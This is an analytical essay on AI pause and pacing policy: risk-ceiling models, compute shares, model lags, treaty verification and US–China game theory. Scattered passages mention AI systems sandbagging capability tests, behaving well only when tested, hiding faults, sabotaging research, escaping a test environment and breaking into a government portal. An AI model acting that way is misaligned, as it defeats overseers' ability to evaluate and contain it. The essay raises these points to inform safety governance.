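Gan tests whether a regulator can keep two promises at once: that danger will stay below a limit and that development won't fall too far behind. The limit is a combined hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies, or about 1.6% each. AI must also reach every level of capability no more than 12 months late, since a rival would need about a year to catch up.

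Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Researchers would have to halve it 5.84 times. If all the company's computing power went to safety, each halving would take 2.94 months, so reaching the ceiling would take at least 5.84 × 2.94 = 17.2 months. Takeoff may last no more than 18 + 12 = 30 months, so there appears to be enough time.

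But nobody knows how productive safety research is. If it were half as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum would double to 34.4 months and the regulator would have to break one of the promises. No rule can keep both promises if productivity is below 17.2/30, or about 0.57, of the assumed level.

The result depends on how dangerous AI is to begin with. If developing AI at full speed carried a 25% risk instead of 75% and nothing else changed, the minimum would fall from 17.2 months to about 10.5, and the regulator could keep both promises even if research were less productive.

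Passing this test doesn't guarantee success, because a company that spends everything on safety never develops anything. Gan therefore proposes a policy called *learn-then-replay*. For the first 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and its models don't improve. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, exactly a year late.

The delay reduces the share of computing power that the second stage needs. Computing power quadruples in a year, so 12.5% of the new total equals half of the old total. The other 87.5% can go to safety, which keeps improving during development. This version keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. At 0.69, the chance of disaster is 8%. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can't say whether any policy would work.

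Customers would get nothing for 30 months. Over five years, they would lose only 13% of the value of the company's services, because the company would have more computing power and better models in the later years. If the regulator could be sure that research was at least as productive as Gan assumes, a less strict pause would be enough. The company would learn for 7.5 months, then give 21% of its computing power to capability research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers, who would lose 4.1% over five years. Good measurements of safety research would therefore be valuable before any pause, because they would show how strict the pause had to be.

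### The assumption that separates the two cases

Whether to pause early or late depends heavily on how much early safety knowledge still works on later models. Gan compares start dates for a 12-month pause in which the company moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety. The risk without a pause is 75% in every row.

| Productivity of safety research by the end of takeoff | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
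|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | 100% | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | 100% | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Tripling the productivity of research justifies a long wait only if early knowledge also fades. Even then, starting too early gives up only about 3 points of risk reduction. Starting too late is worse. Under the assumptions in the first row, Gan's equations imply that starting in month 9.2 would lower the risk by about 51 points instead of 60. A regulator choosing between starting immediately and starting in month 9.2 would need to be about 74% sure that the last row's assumptions hold to prefer waiting.

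The written reasoning of OpenAI's models has become harder to monitor, which is some evidence that safety knowledge goes out of date. But we can't tell from this one method what share of all safety knowledge would still apply after a whole takeoff.

Bostrom's model favours a late pause more easily than Gan's because it puts the danger from AI at the launch, so a company can hold a finished system for a year without the system adding to the risk. In Gan's model, danger builds up throughout development, and holding a very capable system is dangerous too. If all of Gan's hazard came at the end, any rise in research productivity would make a later pause better. People who favour waiting therefore need to believe that companies can contain the system while they study it. OpenAI's agents have escaped one testing environment, which should make us less confident of that.

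A ceiling on monthly risk can also change the best date to start a pause. Under the assumptions in the last row, with a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, only a pause that starts between months 13.5 and 15.8 keeps risk within the ceiling. An earlier pause doesn't produce enough lasting knowledge in 12 months, and a later one starts after monthly risk has already passed the ceiling. Gan generally advises finding the dates that keep monthly risk within the ceiling, then choosing the one that lowers total risk most.

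### Four forms of pause and pacing

The AI Futures Project proposes four ways for the United States to pace its AI companies.

| Form | Example | What inspectors must observe | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pause | All computing power serves outside customers | That no computing power trains or improves models | Companies stockpile training data, and people keep finding more efficient methods |
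| Minimum compute shares | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | What each job is for, and whether companies publish their safety work | Companies disguise capability research as customer or safety work |
| Lag on research models | AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Which model the company uses for each piece of research | Companies disguise research as some other kind of work |
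| Cap on monthly risk | No company may create more than a 1% existential risk a month | The risk itself, as estimated by outside assessors | Assessors make mistakes or give in to pressure |

A full pause is the easiest kind to set up, and the AI Futures Project sees it as a stopgap while the government prepares something better. But if every chip serves customers, safety researchers have none to work with. In Gan's model, learning continues at half its usual speed, because the company still learns from the models its customers use. Allowing safety research would help, but inspectors would then have to distinguish it from capability research, which is often impossible when one project contributes to both.

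*Minimum compute shares* deal with this problem by requiring companies to publish the work they do with their safety share. If a company used that share to find a better way to train models, it would pay for the work and its competitors would get the result. But companies may keep their most advanced code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the experiments less useful. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it to 25% once the rules worked. It would also bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data, so that they couldn't have a friendly customer do capability research for them.

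Another drawback of fixed shares is that most of the extra time comes while models are relatively weak, whereas the AI Futures Project wants it later. A government could tighten the shares as models become more capable, but it would need reliable tests of their capability, and companies might make their models underperform to avoid stricter limits.

A *lag on research models*, which would make companies do their AI research with older models, slows progress more at high levels of capability. At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks the best models can handle grows about 5.7-fold in nine months. Under a nine-month lag, a company whose newest model could handle 27-hour tasks would have to do its research with one that could handle tasks of about five hours. The rule also delays the point at which a misaligned model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. People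 who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly have less reason to object, because if they are right, the lag would slow progress less.

Amodei proposes a much shorter version of this rule, with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. A nine-month lag is three to four and a half times as long as that, and about 20 times as long as Anthropic's 14 days.

A *cap on monthly risk* limits the danger directly. A company could advance when it had strong evidence of safety, and would have a reason to withdraw a misaligned model or choose a safer but less efficient design. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would each estimate the company's risk, and the government would use a weighted average. The AI Futures Project considers this the best form if the government does it well. But assessors would have to quantify the risk of something that has never happened, and a hostile government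 could use their estimates to punish a company it disliked. A company could also keep this month's risk low while neglecting the research needed for next year's models.

Even a successful cap on the hazard could leave the total risk high. The AI Futures Project notes that American aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour, far below 1% a month. In Gan's scenario, a hazard that stayed at the 0.0492 ceiling for all 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of disaster. The total risk under learn-then-replay is much lower because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of that time. To limit total risk, a regulator would need to cap it as well as the hazard.

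The forms also differ in what happens if safety research is weak. Fixed shares, lags and pauses set when AI will advance but leave the level of risk uncertain. A cap fixes the level of risk, so the length of the delay depends on how productive the research is. In Gan's scenario, enforcing the cap delays development by 12 months if research is as productive as he assumes, 25 months if it is half as productive and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

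If safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares raise the chance of disaster by 5.4 percentage points and a long lag raises it by 16.8, because people spend more time with dangerous models. But a 12-month pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the company later passes through the most dangerous levels more quickly. Many supporters of pacing believe that moving fast makes each step more dangerous. If they are right, the benefit of the pause would shrink or disappear.

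The AI Futures Project would start with the simplest measures, move to either minimum shares or a lag, and work towards a cap on risk. That order makes sense because inspectors can already check how a company uses its chips more easily than they can estimate its chance of losing control of a model.

### How a pause should end

*A fixed end date* is easy to understand and check. The 2023 open letter, for example, asked for a pause of at least six months. But the pause ends on that date whether or not the safety research has worked. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start leaves a 40% risk if safety research is as productive as he assumes, and about 57% if it is half as productive. Companies can also stockpile data and chips for the restart.

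*A safety condition* ends the pause when researchers have shown that the system is safe enough. Bostrom models this with a series of tests. At first, the decision-maker thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, for an average of 50%. A system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth.

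One pass lowers the average estimate from 50% to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%. A second pass would lower it to about 12%, even without counting any safety improvements made between the tests. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to continue working if it keeps failing, which a fixed launch date doesn't allow.

These tests are good at detecting terrible systems but poor at telling fairly dangerous ones apart. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so a few passes can't separate them. Real tests could also mislead in the same way each time, for instance if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves well. Repeating such a test would make people more confident without giving them much new evidence. The results are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on them.

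Someone also has to decide whether a condition has been met. Anthropic's delay combines a minimum of six weeks with a condition, but Anthropic itself decides whether its safety progress is good enough. An outside evaluator would be more credible, especially when the company has a large financial interest in resuming. An expiry date could stop a demanding condition from becoming a permanent ban.

*Staged release* ends the restrictions gradually. A company might first let safety researchers use a model, then a few outside organisations, then the public, and stop if something went wrong. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic paused general releases so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. Restricting release protects the public from misuse, but it does little about a model that is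 dangerous inside the company, such as the internal OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. The stages would therefore have to cover internal use too, especially the point at which a model is allowed to start helping to build its successor.

Development can restart in stages too. In learn-then-replay, the monthly hazard doubles when the company resumes at full pace, because step risk returns on top of state risk. At half that pace, the hazard would rise by only 50% at first. The company would still have to take the same steps, but inspectors would have more time between steps to notice a problem.

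## Checking whether a pause would hold against rivals

A government can order its own AI companies to stop, but not a rival's. If the rival carries on, the government will eventually have to end its pause or fall behind. Two rivals could pause together for longer, but each would need a way to check that the other had stopped.

### How long one country can pause alone

A country's *lead* is how many months it is ahead of its closest rival. The AI Futures Project puts the United States four to eight months ahead of China. The group's *Why America wins* puts the lead at three to six months and forecasts that it will stay the same size, although China could close it by concentrating its chips in a single project.

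The group estimates that if the United States halted, China would take about a year to catch up, which is longer than the US lead. Much of China's progress comes from methods discovered in America and from *distillation*, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Both become less useful as China gets closer to the United States.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how long a rival would take to catch up with a leader that pauses. Suppose the rival is 100 units behind and normally advances about 17 units a month, 3.4 through its own research and 13.3 by copying. At that rate, it is six months behind. Once the leader stops, the rival's research still adds 3.4 units a month, but copying closes only 13.3% of the remaining gap each month, so it adds less as the gap shrinks. After six months the rival is still 31 units behind, and it needs another six months to catch up.

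Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from copying. Gan worked backwards from the AI Futures Project's estimates and found that the share must be about 80% if the lead is six months and catching up takes a year. If China copied nothing, it would catch up in six months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also estimates that a pause by the United States alone would last roughly six months.

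A pause could also slow China down, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer new methods to steal. American companies are far from able to keep out a foreign state's hackers, so if they raced to superhuman AI, China might have it soon afterwards. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could end up with a larger lead if it slowed down and used the time to secure its models. In Gan's simulations, halving the rate of copying lengthens the time a rival needs to catch up from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the rival's research capacity, as limits on chip sales might, lengthens it only to 13.3. Gan doesn't estimate what either measure would cost.

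Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this kind of pause "burning a lead". He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. A cautious country or company can pause this way without anyone's permission, but it gets only as much time as its lead allows. If everyone races to build a lead to burn later, nobody may have much of one.

The safety a country gains this way depends on what happens when somebody finishes takeoff. Gan starts from the illustrative 75% risk in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* and adds a second country that is racing. The table shows the chance that either country causes a catastrophe.

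| What the countries do | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger from the other | Risk if both carry on until they finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| The leader alone obeys a cap on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| The leader alone does its AI research with older models | 87% | 97% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

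The middle column assumes that the winner can make the loser's AI safe or shut it down. Nobody can test this assumption. Without it, a pause by one country hardly helps, because the other country's AI remains almost as dangerous as before.

The cap and the use of older models look good when a country has no rivals, but with rivals they are worse than an open race (middle column). They slow the leader mostly near the end of takeoff, so the follower catches up and the world has two extremely dangerous programmes for longer. The AI Futures Project expects to adjust for this by setting the cap at a level the United States could meet while staying ahead, and relaxing it if China sped up.

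### What builds up during a pause

Companies could keep buying chips during a pause, which would add to the sudden jump that Barnett fears when the pause ends. The stock of unused computing power and methods is called an *overhang*.

In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, and research speed grows with the square root of computing power. A takeoff that would last 18 months if it started now would last 11.2 months after a one-year pause and 6.5 months after a two-year pause. The one-year pause would therefore postpone the end of takeoff by only about five months, and the two-year pause by 24 + 6.5 − 18 = 12.5 months.

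A regulator still in charge when the pause ended could prevent the jump by limiting the share of chips that companies use for capability research, as Gan's learn-then-replay policy does. The AI Futures Project worries more about an international pause that collapses after several years, when nobody is in charge. It compares the idle chips to "dry tinder" and has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" for that case.

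The overhang might be smaller than these figures suggest. Gan assumes that computing power grows at the same rate with or without a pause, but investors who expected a long pause would have less reason to pay for new data centres.

Progress in algorithms is harder to control than chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a group with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and a group with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. But a few people working on algorithms are much easier to hide than a data centre, and AI could do more of their work than it has in the past.

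### How long two rivals could keep a joint pause

Gan finds that a one-year pause is only slightly more effective if both countries join. The risk is 29% if only the leader pauses and 27% if both do, assuming the first to finish ends the danger. The advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer without the follower catching up. A 36-month joint pause lowers the risk to 2.3% if both countries comply.

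Gan tests this with a model in which two countries each choose to develop AI or pause. A country that pauses stops improving its AI but continues its safety research. Each country values survival at 1 and control over the world's strategic future at another 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither develops AI, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each can expect half of the control, so each country's payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The other payoffs follow in the same way.

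| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| This country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without inspections, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get a payoff of 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused. A country that cheats on a pause gets 3.2 if it isn't caught, but only 1.0 if inspectors catch it in time for the other country to restart its own programme. A 32% chance of being caught is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, because the expected payoff from cheating is then about 2.5 (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2). But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two thirds of the time.

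To catch cheating in time, inspectors have to find it before the cheat overtakes the paused leader. This catch-up time is 12 months at the start of the pause. But both countries keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years, even though neither country's permitted models have changed. Inspectors then have to find cheating sooner, which costs more. Once the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months, adequate inspections would cost each country more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so the agreement is no longer worth having. In the main example, this happens at month 18.9.

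Gan repeats the calculation for a slower takeoff.

| | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-up time at the start of the pause | 12 months | 12 months |
| Catch-up time after 24 months | 5.7 months | 5.8 months |
| Last month in which both countries gain from the agreement | 18.9 | 19.1 |
| The same, if they also verify equal safety research | 25.5 | 31.7 |
| Risk with a 24-month joint pause | 7% | 26% |
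| Risk with a 36-month joint pause | 2.3% | 10.3% |

The length of takeoff hardly changes how long the agreement lasts, because Gan gives the follower the same six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time in both cases. But the slower takeoff leaves much more risk, mostly from the follower, which learns about safety at half the leader's rate. This is why an agreement that requires equal safety research helps so much. The model stops applying at the 31.7-month figure, because the 36-month pause would then end before a cheat could catch up.

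Other inputs matter more. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement is worth keeping until month 31.8, but if they cost twice as much, it is never worth keeping. The limit falls to month 10.9 if either the leader needs two months to restart after catching a cheat or computing power doubles every three months instead of six. An agreement between near equals is harder still. A rival that is six months behind but has equal computing power needs only 4.4 months to catch up, so at the standard cost of inspections the two countries could never agree to start.

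Gan chose the values of survival, control and inspection without evidence, so month 18.9 isn't a forecast. The general result, that time to respond shrinks for as long as chips accumulate, is firmer. If both countries stopped adding chips, the catch-up time would stay at 12 months. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran similarly aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, partly by limiting its centrifuges. But an agreement can fail for other reasons. The United States left the deal in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied.

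In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. Those five years are more than three times as long as the pause that Gan's main example allows, so the two countries would need limits on chips, much cheaper inspections or a bigger gain from cooperating.

The game treats overtaking the paused leader as a decisive victory, which is somewhat questionable. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader during a 36-month pause, but then has nobody left to copy and still finishes takeoff second. If only finishing first counted, the follower would have no reason to cheat, and the agreement would depend on the leader's temptation to break it, which the model treats much more roughly.

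The other difficulty is whether a country would restart after catching its rival cheating. The game uses fairly mild risks. When Gan puts in the simulated risk of 80% for a race, the honest country would rather keep waiting than join in, so its threat to restart isn't believable and no amount of inspection deters cheating. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. The agreement is then worth keeping only until month 10.4. Convincing governments that a race would be deadly could therefore make them keener to sign an agreement but less able to enforce it by threatening to race.

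### When self-interest favours a moratorium

In Gan's game, a country wants to advance even if it knows that its rival has stopped. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that this need not be true of superintelligence. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition, but their argument can be checked step by step.

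Their game also has two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each races or pauses. Four things determine what they do: how far apart they are, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be, and how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence. A safe win is worth 1. The harm from losing control, C, can be much larger than 1 because it includes extinction. A country that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

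In a simplified version of the condition, two equal countries each have a 50% chance of winning if both race or both pause. If only one races, it has a 90% chance. A safe loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe can happen only if a country that raced wins.

If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.9 × 0.15C, or 0.765 − 0.135C, so racing is better only if C is below about 2. If the rival races, pausing is worth 0.1 − 0.135C and racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15C, so racing is better if C is below about 22.

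Both countries therefore race if C is below 2, a world Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. If C is above 22, both pause whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony. If C is between 2 and 22, which they call Trust, each country wants to do what the other does. A moratorium is then stable once both countries have stopped, but a race is stable too. So in this example a moratorium can be stable if each government considers losing control more than twice as bad as winning would be good, a condition that anyone who takes extinction seriously would easily meet.

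The threshold for C drops further if losing the race isn't so bad. If a safe loss is worth 0.3, a country will join its rival in pausing when C is above about 1.1. But the threshold rises steeply for leaders who doubt the danger. If they think racing carries a 1% risk instead of 15%, C has to be above 43.

A fourth world, Subversion, appears when the countries are unequal. The frontrunner is confident enough of winning that it can pause, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking the frontrunner. This is awkward for the United States, which is ahead of the country it most wants to restrain.

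Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the situation to a stag hunt, in which each hunter will help to catch the stag if the others do, but will otherwise chase a hare. In one example, rushing carries a 50% chance of extinction and mutual restraint carries 10%, so a country that rushed while its rival held back would raise its own risk by 40 percentage points. Assuming that the rival is bound to cheat can then be self-fulfilling. But Carlsmith notes that a leader who doesn't believe in the danger will rush anyway.

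That makes leaders' beliefs the main obstacle in this model. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control is rising. They point to open letters by experts and to a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. This is good evidence about experts and the public, but the players in the model are governments, which may see things differently. Roussel and colleagues also say that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium.

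Each government would also need to verify that the other had stopped. A stable moratorium keeps either side from wanting to cheat only if each is sure that the other doesn't want to.

### A draft treaty and a trade threat

The most detailed plan for verifying a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Its draft agreement starts with the United States and China, which would lead an executive council and bring in other countries through benefits, sanctions and export controls. The institute wants nearly every country to join because it expects someone else would catch up within a couple of years if only those two stopped.

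The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations in total. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need no approval. The ban is strict by present standards, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the limit to train. People could keep using existing models.

To enforce these limits, governments would have to find the chips. The draft forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips by tracking supply chains and electricity use, and inspectors would have continuous access to declared chips. New chips would be easier to track, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones or the machines that produce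 them.

Better methods would gradually weaken these limits, so the draft also restricts research. The drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work, and governments would check on them through interviews and whistleblowers. If a country tried to develop superintelligence anyway, the others would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project.

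The restrictions would end when the danger had passed. Possible conditions include several years of success in solving problems with keeping AI aligned with human goals, and a single AI project that the whole world could monitor. The drafters acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections could expose secrets, and that there isn't yet the political will to adopt the plan. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

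Like Barnett, Carlsmith worries about the surveillance needed to rule out secret research. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining a treaty that banned such weapons but had no effective way of detecting violations. Restarting is also a problem, because international assessors would need to see how a new model works before approving it, and the country that built it would expect their findings to reach its rival's secret projects. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could still be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous AI for at least a few years, mainly by controlling chips. That is more optimistic than Gan's main example, but the two are compatible if inspections turn out to be cheap.

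A plan for inspections doesn't give China a reason to accept them. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib and Goldstein want the United States to bring about a mutual deal by threatening to throttle trade.

Gan's formulas give some idea of what such a threat could add. Suppose China would lose 0.5 if it refused the agreement or was caught breaking it. Racing would then be worth 0.5 to China instead of 1.0, and cheating would be less attractive. With everything else unchanged, the agreement would be worth keeping for about 26 months instead of 19. On these numbers, a sanction still wouldn't support a pause of several years.

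The calculation leaves out retaliation. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* points out that China controls roughly 70% of the world's rare earth supply and has already restricted exports. Supply chains also got around earlier tariffs. At one time Intel, Qualcomm and two other American chipmakers all earned more in China than at home, so US restrictions hurt them too. A trade threat could also confirm China's suspicion that talk of AI safety is a way of holding it back. The threat would probably work best if the deal visibly limited both countries and lifted the pressure in return.

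### What rivals have agreed so far

Scientists have paused a promising technology before. In July 1974, eleven American researchers led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the danger. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal rules in 1976.

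This moratorium is encouraging because it held across borders without a treaty or inspectors. But it lasted only seven months and covered a few kinds of experiment in a small field. Most of the researchers depended on public money and the good opinion of their colleagues, whereas AI companies have investors to repay and their governments see AI as a source of military power. The closest equivalent today would be a short pause on one dangerous activity, with a date set for deciding what comes next.

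AI researchers have begun with a milder request. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, but it didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately. Salib and Goldstein note that by early October the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for slower development. Anthropic has since held back some of its own training, but only for weeks, which is well under even the shortest estimate of the American lead.

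In September 2026 both President Trump and the Chinese government rejected a slowdown, but they have been more willing to talk. Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) reported that the two countries said they would resume official discussions of AI safety after a two-year halt. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that such talks could become another attempt to contain China. Thorbecke suggests a modest goal for the talks, with each side learning what the other fears about AI and what it is doing in response. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that worries about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' next meeting.

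McFaul (2026) mentions in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that Trump spoke of joint guardrails in November and was on his way to China on the 18th. A guardrail could be anything from an emergency telephone line to a limit on training, so the remark is weak evidence about whether he would accept a pause. American policy is also divided. On 2 December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described a choice between making deals with China over technology and strictly enforcing controls on chips and computing power, and considered a middle path more likely than either.

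The two governments have agreed to talk about AI safety, but not to limit what their models can do, count each other's chips or let inspectors into their data centres. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try some form of pacing soon, and warns that policymakers will choose a flawed version unless someone works out the details first.

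## Comparing a window of years with a window of decades

A year may be the longest pause one country can sustain. Whether a year is enough depends partly on how much time the world would have to prepare without a pause.

### Time and what people do with it

The default wait is the time until superintelligence arrives without a pause. It needs no treaty or inspectors, whereas a pause lasts only as long as somebody can enforce it. Safety researchers can work during either, so the optimal-delay model treats a year of each the same. The table below uses that model with a 50% risk for a launch today and an r of 0.2, which means safety research cuts the remaining risk by about 18% a year. The background hazard is 2.5% a year for a person alive today and 0.1% a year for humanity.

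| Years before launch | Chance that a person alive today lives to see a successful launch | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 58% | 59% |
| 7.5 | 74% | 88% |
| 30 | 47% | 97% |
| 1, with research five times as productive | 80% | 82% |

For a person alive today, one year of very productive research is better than 7.5 ordinary years, because researchers do five years of work in that year and fewer people die in the meantime. Humanity as a whole does better with the 7.5 ordinary years, because it loses little by waiting and gets more research in total. A plan for a pause therefore has to cover how long it lasts and what researchers will do in that time.

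*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the AI Futures Project's plan for a ten-year slowdown, likewise argues that a good five-year slowdown could reduce the risk far more than a poor ten-year one. Much would depend on whether AI systems did a large share of the safety research, and whether researchers studied the kind of AI that eventually became dangerous. A long slowdown before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented might have produced findings that no longer applied.

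Developers also need to be able to use safer designs even if they take more computing power. For example, countries could agree to ban models that reason in a form people can't read, and developers could then use extra computing power to reach the same level of ability without that kind of reasoning. In a race, a company that did this would fall behind.

The co-author personally estimates the chance of a great future at 95% after a well-run decade-long slowdown, 50% after a decade of crude limits on computing power, and 20% with no slowdown. The gap between the well-run slowdown and the crude one is 45 percentage points, larger than the 30-point gap between the crude one and none.

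### The binding-window test

A window is *binding* when the longest delay that people can sustain is shorter than the delay the risk calls for. The delay the risk calls for is the model's best total wait minus the time that will pass by default. With the same inputs as before, the best total wait is 7.5 years for a person alive today and 23 years for humanity.

| Default wait | Longest pause that holds | Extra delay called for, person alive today | Extra delay called for, humanity | Binding? |
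|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 year | 4.5 years | 20 years | For both |
| 3 years | 10 years | 4.5 years | 20 years | For humanity only |
| 9.5 years | 1 year | None | 13.5 years | For humanity only |
| 30 years | 1 year | None | None | For neither |

In the first case, a one-year pause raises the person's chance from 67% to 70% and humanity's from 72% to 77%. But nobody can provide the extra time, so the best remaining option is to make the research more productive. In the last case, an extra year lowers the person's chance from 47% to 46% and leaves humanity's at 97%, so a pause would benefit neither, even if it were easy to enforce.

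A window can also be binding but do little harm. A ten-year pause after a three-year default wait gives humanity a 95% chance, only two percentage points below the highest chance it could get.

The test assumes that early research still applies to later systems. Suppose only a tenth of what researchers learned over 30 years applied to the AI that was eventually launched. The launch risk would still be 27%, and a person alive at that point would want another 4.5 years. People could therefore have decades of warning and still have less time than they want at the end.

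### A window of a few years

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. They want a worldwide ban on building it. They don't use this model, but in its terms they think the launch risk is very high and safety research is slow. With illustrative inputs of a 95% risk today and an r of 0.05, the best delay is 21 years for a person alive today and 78 years for humanity. Someone who accepted such numbers would see little use in a one-year pause.

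*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from their institute, plans for a halt that could last decades. The drafters accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt it would be enough. They would rather prepare for a long halt that leaders could end early than a short one leaders might have to extend. Governments would also need time to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power, even if alignment turned out to be easy.

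Proponents of a pause want to stop early because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a company has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe in ordinary use, governments have to control every copy of it as well as the training of new models. That would intrude much further into people's lives than controlling training alone.

Without the draft's ban on some research, the halt would work for only a limited time. By the drafters' figures, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years developers could train, without anyone's approval, a model as capable as one at the draft's upper limit today. A single invention could shorten this time, since the transformer alone equaled around two years of ordinary progress.

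People who think a worldwide ban is unachievable can turn to emergency pacing, in which a government slows its own companies by months and directs as much effort as possible into safety. With a default wait of three years and a one-year pause, making research five times as productive during the pause would raise humanity's chance from 77% to 90%. That is most of what a ten-year pause with ordinary research would achieve.

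Nobody has shown that safety research can speed up that much. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, doubts that a few months would be enough even with expert-level AI to help. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he points out that a misaligned model might hide its faults until it no longer had to, so researchers can't rely on testing it and fixing what they find. Developers might also have to stop several times and retrain a model with a different design. He expects the whole process to take more than a year.

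Still, emergency pacing could be the first step towards something longer. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he partly regrets writing a scenario in which nothing important happens until the United States has a deal with China. He now thinks a deal is more likely if the United States has already started to regulate its own companies.

### A negotiated decade

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a middle course between a short pause and a ban lasting many decades. In this scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China delay it until 2040. The group calls the policy "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The alternatives it considers are racing at full speed, slowing down by a few months while staying ahead of China, slowing down while also holding China back by force or sabotage, and shutting down AI development.

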